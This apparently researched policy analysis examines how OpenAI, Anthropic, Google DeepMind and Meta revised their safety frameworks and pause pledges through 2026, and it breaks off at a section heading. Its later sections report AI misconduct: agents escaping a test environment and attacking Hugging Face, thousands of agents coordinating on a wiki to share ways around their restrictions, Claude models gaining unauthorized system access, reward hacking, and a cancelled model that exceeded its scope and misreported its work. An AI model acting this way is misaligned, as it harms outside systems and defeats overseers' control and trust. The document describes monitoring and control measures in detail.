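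OpenAI did publish results for these models under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections in response. The company thus disclosed Astra's cyber risk, and a tier number would have added little on that subject.

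The Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, according to The Midas Project. OpenAI's system card for Astra does describe a system that watches for misaligned behaviour in real time, Capital reports. But the card does not give the model's tier, so readers can't tell whether this monitoring meets the company's own requirements for a model with Astra's level of risk.

OpenAI had reason to be especially careful in this category. In July, it disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. In early September, researchers described how thousands of OpenAI's agents had used an old German wiki to communicate. The agents posted about 18,000 messages over roughly six weeks, sharing answers and ways around the restrictions on their environments.

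Whether the omission was a breach depends largely on what OpenAI promised to make public. According to Fortune, OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments that include loss of control. If the framework contains that promise, OpenAI broke it in the three system cards. If OpenAI promised only to assign a tier, it could have complied privately. However, in the statements that Forlini quotes, OpenAI did not claim to have assigned any tiers, though that claim would have been the simplest answer to the charge.

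SB 53 weakens the second defence. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines to include a model evading human control. An entirely private assessment would not satisfy that duty. OpenAI could still argue that the discussion in its system cards is a sufficient summary even without a tier, since OpenAI devised the tiers and the law does not mention them. That argument would address the duty to report, but not whether the company had followed its framework.

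Nobody in the published exchange disputes that the tiers are missing, so the case against OpenAI is stronger here than for GPT-5.3-Codex. The omission would also be easy to correct. After the accusation, OpenAI (2026) recorded an update to its alignment evaluations on 22 September and a new appendix about always-on agents on 29 September in the change log of Astra's system card. Neither entry mentions risk tiers.

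### Anthropic's separate document for the law

The charge against Anthropic is that its framework for complying with SB 53 is weak, not that the company broke a rule. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published this Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The Midas Project calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" and says it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The group also says the more detailed commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy have no legal force. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, arguing that it would make every company explain how it evaluates and reduces risks.

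The arrangement matters most when a promise becomes hard to keep. If Anthropic skipped a precaution that appears only in its voluntary policy, critics could call it a breach, but the state would have difficulty penalizing the company. Anthropic could also weaken the voluntary policy without changing the binding document. In February 2026, it removed its pledge to pause from the voluntary policy.

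The Midas Project's article includes no reply from Anthropic to this charge. A fair defence would be that a company will soon make fewer promises if all of them are legally enforceable. A separate voluntary policy lets Anthropic try stricter rules before it knows whether they work, and without it the public might have had only the thinner document. But anyone making this defence has to accept that Anthropic's more demanding promises, by this account, fall outside SB 53, a law that was supposed to make companies keep their word.

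OpenAI's two documents differ somewhat from this pattern. Its document for regulators is broader than the Preparedness Framework in one respect, because it covers loss of control, which the framework does not assess as a separate risk. The disagreement over Astra still shows how a second framework can make it harder to establish which rules a company must follow and where it must report the results.

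Independent audits would help with a case like the missing tiers, because an auditor could check whether OpenAI had assigned them. They would help less with Anthropic's compliance framework, because, as The Midas Project concedes, an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it. The group therefore wants someone other than the developers to write the standards. Its model is American accounting, where a private board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which licensed private bodies would compete to develop the methods and the government would decide what they must achieve.

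Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that the freedom SB 53 gives companies is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for politicians to prescribe the best safety practices. The Midas Project agrees that legislators should not write the technical standards, but does not think the job should therefore fall to the companies. In March 2026, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress followed that recommendation in full, developers' compliance with their own frameworks would again be voluntary.

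## Frameworks rewritten to ask less

A developer that finds its safety framework too demanding can rewrite it instead of breaking it. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. These pledges matter more to the safer-hands claim than late reports or missing risk tiers, because Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect a Western leader to slow down when safety requires it.

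### Old and new conditions for stopping

| Company | What used to require a stop | What requires one now | Who decides | Whether rivals' conduct counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model approaching a capability threshold without adequate safeguards (from September 2023) | A model that could dramatically speed up AI research, if its risks are not contained and Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match (from February 2026) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a separate trust | Yes. It used to matter only as an exception |
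| OpenAI | A "high" risk score after safeguards barred release, and a "critical" score barred further development (December 2023) | The same two levels, until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI may require weaker safeguards if a rival has released a comparable system without them (April 2025) | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Yes, since April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | A model nearing a threshold before safeguards were ready. Google would hold release or development, or add further checks (May 2024) | Release waits until Google approves a case that the model is safe (September 2025). Pause pledge weakened or voided by June 2026, according to the Index | An internal governance body | Yes. Since February 2025, Google's use of the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
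| Meta | A "critical" risk that Meta could not reduce (February 2025) | Pause pledge weakened or voided by June 2026, according to the Index | Senior leaders | Indirectly. Meta counted only dangers that its model would "uniquely enable" |

In December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting development in all four frameworks. OpenAI and Google had already made their safeguards depend partly on what rivals did. A company could therefore weaken its promise and still get credit for having one.

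The evidence is thinner for Google and Meta than for the other two. The Index's reviewers made their finding about all four companies together. They separately urged Google to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing, but their main recommendations to Meta did not mention pausing. Meta's original wording also allowed it to argue that its model did not "uniquely" enable anything if a rival's model already offered the same dangerous help.

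Google's and Meta's frameworks now cover more dangers than the first versions did, but the companies promise less about stopping when they find one. The Index credits Google with extending its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and models used only inside the company, and Meta with adding provisions on loss of control.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, four days after the Financial Times reported that it had cut testing from months to days. The new version dealt with the possibility that another developer might release a system with high-risk abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements for that kind of risk, on four conditions:

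- it rigorously confirms that the rival has done this
- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Suppose a rival offers the public an unfiltered model that can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. Anyone who wants that help can now get it, so a filter on OpenAI's model prevents less harm than before. The filter still annoys biologists with legitimate questions and costs money to run. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that a lighter filter would leave the world about as safe.

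The second condition is the weak point. Each company that follows a careless rival can say that its own model adds little risk because the ability is already available. If four companies reason this way, a determined person has five models to try, and the danger remains even if the rival later fixes its model. The fourth condition sets a minimum for safeguards, but that minimum is low if the rival has none. The requirement to acknowledge the change publicly is probably the most useful, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has met it.

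OpenAI could have tried to use the clause to justify weaker safeguards in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. About a week earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, by Stein-Perlman's account without meaningful safeguards. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as its first model with "High" biological capability and applied the safeguards that this rating required. It also did not appeal to the clause in its published replies about GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra. The clause has made it easier for OpenAI to lower its standards, but there is no public sign that OpenAI has used it.

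OpenAI's leaders would make the decision and can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, a power the Index's reviewers want them to give up.

### Anthropic's earlier duty to pause

Anthropic made the strongest of the original promises. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, defined levels of model ability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. The policy's second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

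The duty always had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones and endangered the world, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American government to regulate. OpenAI's April 2025 clause is similar. Anthropic could also revise the whole policy, but people outside the company could easily think that it had bound itself.

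Anthropic admitted some small failures to comply in the policy's first year. One set of evaluations was three days late, and some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the failures posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. The delay was minor, but Anthropic was already responding to a missed requirement partly by relaxing it. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

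### The lead condition in RSP 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the duty to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are demanding, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans is clearest for new biological and chemical weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model will not significantly increase the danger, even if someone steals the weights. That would probably require security good enough to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply safeguards at least as strong as its current ones to more uses, study the most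 worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers. The earlier policy would have required Anthropic to pause if it fell short of the required standard, but version 3.0 allows it to continue even if it falls short of its own recommendation.

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The promise applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

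In the first case, Anthropic has developed the model or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can do so. But the duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' level of protection, and delay until it does.

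Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model and can't show that it is safe. If its nearest rival is a year behind, Anthropic has to wait, though for no longer than its lead lasts. If OpenAI and Google are three months behind and both have strong safeguards, Anthropic has to match their safeguards. But if xAI is also three months behind and has weak safeguards, neither promise applies, even though OpenAI and Google have strong ones.

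Doubt has the same effect, because each promise applies only with strong or clear evidence, and a developer rarely has clear evidence of what its competitors will finish next. Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in. Even if no competitor has released a comparable or better model, the duty to delay may end because Anthropic can't rule out that one soon will. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* makes the new promise sound stronger than it is by reporting that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

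The RSP's lead condition closely follows Amodei's argument that a leader can use part of its lead for safety. But the condition does not mention countries, and most of Anthropic's closest competitors are American. If the United States were two years ahead of China but Anthropic were two months ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic would have no duty to wait.

### Risk reports and outside reviews

In exchange, Anthropic promised more information about its models and its plans. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report covering its public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. In each report, Anthropic has to describe the evidence and the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It has to disclose that a model is dangerous even when rivals' models are equally dangerous.

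These reports go further than a typical system card. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes a long chapter to whether the company's models might secretly pursue goals of their own. The chapter divides its argument into separate claims, such as that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and includes a section on limitations. Anthropic also had its model Claude review the assessment.

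Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models are already risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint directors. Their approval and the board's are a useful check on an argument that OpenAI's leaders could accept by themselves.

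Anthropic also promised outside reviews, but requires one only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete version of the report and publish their judgement, including whether the omissions were justified, but they cannot stop a release.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals it calls public targets and "not hard commitments". It has met some of them. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this with an automated system on 6 October, almost three months early. By April it had also met a goal of launching ambitious security projects, which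 is easier than finishing them. This record is evidence that Anthropic still does safety work it is not bound to do, but not that it would pause, because none of these goals required it to hold back a model.

### Four more versions and the threshold of November 2026

Anthropic amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times between April and July 2026. In April, it made explicit that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since 8 July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises do not cover, a commitment that is hard to breach because it only requires the company to consider pausing.

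Some changes tightened outside control. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. Another change reduced the number of employees who can check what Anthropic leaves out of its public reports. Version 3.0 gave all staff with ordinary clearance the full text of the reports. Since July, Anthropic has had to give it to at least 200 employees, while the others receive a version with a few omissions.

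Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated research, which determines whether a model counts as highly capable. In February, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Since July, Anthropic has considered the threshold met in either of two cases:

- its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost
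- it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and further acceleration seems likely.

Doubling is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's illustration, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. Anthropic also would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress were running out, although critics might expect the rule to cover this case. It argued that such a trend might well continue without accelerating, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement.

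In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by then. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The lower end of that range is well short of doubling, so the estimate does not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

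Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic had written that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed only that model, while the filing considered the overall trend.

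Both promises to delay apply only when a company is about to develop a highly capable model, and a company that expects its next models to cross the threshold arguably meets that condition. Before either promise required a delay, Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that all the close ones were careful. Neither seems likely in such a tight race, so Anthropic may well have reached its most serious threshold without having any duty to stop.

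On 30 November, however, Anthropic suspended the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is evidence that a company may hold back even without a binding pledge. The pause does not restore the earlier promise, which covered training as well as release and did not leave the decision to the company's judgement at the time. The policy may also change again. Earlier in November, Anthropic was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

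### The defence of the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original RSP and later joined Anthropic, defended dropping the duty to pause. In a passage quoted by The Midas Project, he wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". The people who judged whether a model had reached a threshold knew that a positive answer could force a very costly slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

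The tests left room for such pressure to affect the results. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models, but would not by itself have forced a pause. The company was already publishing a report of that kind. But its models were getting closer to the more demanding thresholds, and it was getting harder to produce evidence that they were still below them.

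On this view, a softer rule can produce more honest reports, because a company that loses less by admitting a danger has less reason to deny it. The argument gets some support from November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its most serious threshold. It would have had a strong reason to delay that admission if it then had to stop work. But if METR is right that Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by July, the softer rule did not produce a prompt admission. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had not always recognized a significant acceleration immediately.

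Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the change by telling TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic expands on this in the RSP, arguing that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones stop and the others continue, it says, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and those that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

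This argument applies the safer-hands claim to a single company, holding that Anthropic should stay at the frontier because whoever replaced it would be worse. Its strength depends largely on how long the pause would be and how much the company would lose. Delaying one release by three months would be unlikely to leave Anthropic unable to do research, but a pause of several years might. The old policy could in principle have required either. An obvious compromise would have been to keep an unconditional promise of a short delay, but Anthropic made even a short delay depend on its rivals.

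Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its competitors can also make this argument, and OpenAI and Google have both adopted versions of it. If each company will stop only when the others are safe or far behind, none has to stop first, even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped. Anthropic responds that regulation should bind all developers, which is consistent with its support for SB 53. Until regulation does so, the argument explains why a company might break an earlier promise but offers outsiders no substitute for that promise.

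### A prediction from 2024 and the "moving goalpost"

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this outcome in July 2024, when Anthropic's policy was less than a year old. They wrote that such policies "on their own can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Without assuming bad faith, they argued that training a frontier model costs so much that a developer depends on investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company founded to pursue safety therefore has to behave much like one that maximizes profit to stay at the frontier.

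Nineteen months later Anthropic dropped its central promise, and its staff cited commercial pressure. This supports the prediction, which could easily have failed, though it was not right in every respect. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added reports and reviews that took time and caused it some embarrassment. Hermle and Leicht also emphasized pressure from investors, whereas Karnofsky and Kaplan talked about rivals. The two pressures are hard to separate, because investors mostly object to a pause when rivals will take the customers.

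The Index's reviewers were harsher, calling the retreat from pause pledges a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" and asking Anthropic to reverse it. The phrase fits some of the changes better than others. Anthropic rewrote its research threshold more than once in 2026 but then declared that it had met the threshold, which would be surprising if the rewrites were meant to avoid it. Its May revision of the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons made one requirement stricter and another looser. The model must now be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon's effects need only be comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas previously they had to be far worse.

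The reviewers' charge is more convincing about the consequences of crossing a threshold. A company does not need to adjust a test if it has already reduced the consequences of failing it. Before February 2026, Anthropic had to stop if its safeguards at a threshold were inadequate, but since then it has mostly had to explain itself.

### Dropped bans on military use

The four companies also withdrew promises about who could use their models. OpenAI deleted its general ban on military use in January 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November, and Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic also moved from restricting military work to seeking it, but kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. On the day Anthropic published RSP 3.0, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until the end of the week to relax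 those limits. Anthropic refused and lost the contract. The Index's reviewers still criticized it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. These reversals are weak evidence of how carefully a company tests its models, and some advocates of the safer-hands claim want democracies to have the military advantage. But the reversals weaken any version of the claim that relies on Western labs keeping their technology away from war. The reviewers also noted American allegations that leading Chinese firms have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny.

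### Whether an announced revision breaks a promise

Anthropic did not breach its policy by replacing it, because it had always reserved the right to make changes. It published the new version with its reasons and, as far as its published assessments show, did so before it had a model that the old rule would have forced it to hold back. Quietly ignoring the old rule would have been much worse.

Many people nonetheless feel, with some justification, that Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked the company for its candour but argued that it had "importantly broke[n] promises, that people relied upon". He thinks this makes it harder for labs and governments to trust one another later. A promise can be binding in the ordinary sense even if its terms allow changes, because its purpose is to let others plan. Lawmakers planned around company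 frameworks, which GovAI notes became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Some people may also have joined Anthropic or supported it partly because of the pledge.

How far the small print excuses Anthropic depends on what people could reasonably have expected. A reader of the 2024 version could have known that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a reckless rival endangered the world. But RSP 3.0 goes beyond that exception. By Anthropic's own account, no such rival had appeared when it dropped the general duty, and it can now lower its safeguards if it lacks a clear lead, without finding that a rival has been reckless. It is therefore fair, in ordinary language, to call the change a broken promise, but not a breach.

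The Seoul commitments complicate this verdict because they also include a pledge to pause. Anthropic has explained its change of approach, as the commitments require, but has not formally withdrawn from them. If it judged that a model's risks were above its threshold and continued because a rival was close, it would have to argue that its explanation in February 2026 had cancelled a promise it made to governments in May 2024. That defence would be much weaker than its current one.

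The timing is the main difficulty for anyone deciding how far to rely on such promises. The pledge to pause lasted from 2023 until early 2026, a period when the models were mostly too weak to trigger it, and Anthropic withdrew it nine months before announcing that it had met its most serious threshold. A published framework is good evidence of what a company intends to do with its next model or two, but poor evidence of what it will do years later, when it would lose far more by stopping. In *Dive Into The Details*, his second post on the new policy, Mowshowitz wrote that he would normally pay closer attention to the exact wording, but that the policy's basic design principle was flexibility. He still expected the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

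The companies' recent statements on pausing have the same condition. In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause, but none of the three companies offered to go first. According to the Index, each statement depended on several well-funded developers, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that all could verify.

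## Pauses, withheld models and resignations in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for safety reasons in 2026, without waiting for their rivals to do the same. OpenAI suspended training twice, restricted access to its most capable model and cancelled an update to it. Anthropic suspended some tests, some training and, on 30 November, the general release of new advanced models. It had already withdrawn its general duty to pause, and OpenAI's framework let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival was less careful. Their decisions are therefore some of the best evidence that a Western lab will accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety even when its own rules would let it avoid doing so.

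Most of the pauses followed security failures. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services that OpenAI did not name. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, and UK AISI reported another on 4 August.

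How strongly each stop suggests caution depends on the company's reason for it. A company that stops because its framework requires it has kept a rule. A company that stops after its own model has attacked somebody is also protecting itself from lawsuits and further embarrassment, and a careless company might well do the same. A stop that no rule or incident compelled is better evidence of caution.

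| Step | Main reason | Duration | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments and moved staff to security (April) | Its own choice | About a month for the freeze, until early summer for most teams | About 150 product engineers reassigned, most new features paused |
| OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face incident | Incident | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | "Great cost and delays", no figure |
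| Anthropic paused cyber tests and higher-risk training after its own incidents | Incident | Several weeks for most of the training | No figure |
| OpenAI delayed and restricted GPT-6 Astra (August and September) | Its framework | Several weeks' delay, with limits on cyber use after release | Extra checks that sometimes interrupt legitimate work |
| OpenAI paused training again (September) | Incident | 11 days | No figure |
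| OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Its own choice, after internal tests | 50 days until it released GPT-6.2 Astra | One release |
| Anthropic suspended general release of new advanced models (30 November) | Its own choice | Only just begun in December | Not yet clear |

### OpenAI's two training pauses

The fullest account of the first pause is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for deployment. Smaller training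 runs and tests then continued under stricter controls while the largest planned run stayed on hold.

OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no sum and named no delayed release. It said that automated systems now check the reasoning and actions of its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. OpenAI has to provide this computing power during each run, so it can't put it off the way it could with the computing power it pledged to superintelligence research in 2023.

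The Preparedness Framework does not seem to have required the two-week pause. OpenAI said its new approach "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and it was rewriting that document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company did more than it had promised, but only after its agents broke into another company's systems.

The second pause began after a research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. This time it used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the July incident OpenAI had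 cut back the connections between its training environments and the internet but kept some for routine purposes. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that was still connected. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no internet access and intends to keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards.

That finding is awkward for OpenAI because the weaknesses remained after the summer's pause and repairs. OpenAI might have found them if the first pause had been longer. It responded better the second time, stopping more of its work and then changing how it trains models. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November safety policy.

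Outsiders can confirm only some of this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

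The two pauses add up to 25 days, about a seventh of the six months that Aschenbrenner and Amodei had in mind. Still, OpenAI gave up several weeks of its most important training while Anthropic was close behind or ahead. That is evidence against the bleakest version of Aschenbrenner's forecast about close races, but we can infer little from it about whether a company would stop for half a year.

### Astra's restrictions and the cancelled update

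OpenAI's framework had a clearer effect on GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The framework requires stronger safeguards at this level during development and before release, and OpenAI delayed parts of both development and release for several weeks to strengthen those safeguards. It then planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions, and later to widen access for defensive work.

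In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests itself and based one on a failure it already understood. A model can pass such a test and still misbehave in a situation nobody has anticipated.

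OpenAI seems to have followed its framework on cyber risk, although critics dispute how it reported Astra's other risk levels. But the restriction left OpenAI free to sell the model. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber to a few vetted customers. This model was built to find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI rated it Critical too. OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved customers of that programme within weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. There is a good argument for releasing such a model to defenders. OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as serious, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. Even so, OpenAI gives up less by selling a dangerous model to selected customers than it would by withholding it.

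OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, reportedly said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception (Voice of Sikkim, *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*). Less than a month before, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model. A newer version can evidently be less safe than its predecessor, which is a reason to test each version afresh.

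The cancellation is probably OpenAI's best example of restraint, because no published rule or harm to outsiders is known to have forced it. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, since a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product for the businesses OpenAI wants as customers. The commercial damage also looks modest, as the company released GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's price, the next day and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

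Anthropic also has an unreleased model, an internal system called Model 2 that it disclosed in August. Model 2 is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic has no plans to release it. That alone is weak evidence of caution, since developers keep research models private for many reasons, such as cost. Private models can also cause harm. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, according to OpenAI (2026), which deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. The events of July support Stein-Perlman's view that most of the danger comes from what companies do with models internally.

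### Anthropic before and after July

Anthropic took some of its costliest steps before any of the year's public incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task. By spring the company was creating training environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise) faster than it could check them. In April it imposed a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments in use. It also rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of those environments for repair. Anthropic reported these details in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August.

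In the same month, Anthropic began a company-wide security drive that took priority over research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. This is the clearest case of a lab accepting major disruption to its work before harm to outsiders or press reports gave it a reason to. Anthropic also had commercial reasons, because its models had become valuable enough to be targets for theft.

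The drive missed the tests in which Anthropic's models later caused trouble, and Anthropic admitted that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. After the July disclosures, it paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a monitor that detects escape attempts and can block them. By 31 August, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk environments still needed a manual review. Anthropic did not cite its Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason for any of these measures.

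The 30 November suspension affects Anthropic's income more directly because it applies to finished models rather than tests or training. Bloomberg had reported two weeks earlier that Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut, so new shareholders may bear part of the cost. By December, the suspension had not lasted long enough to show whether Anthropic would hold back a model while a rival took its customers.

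### What the companies noticed late

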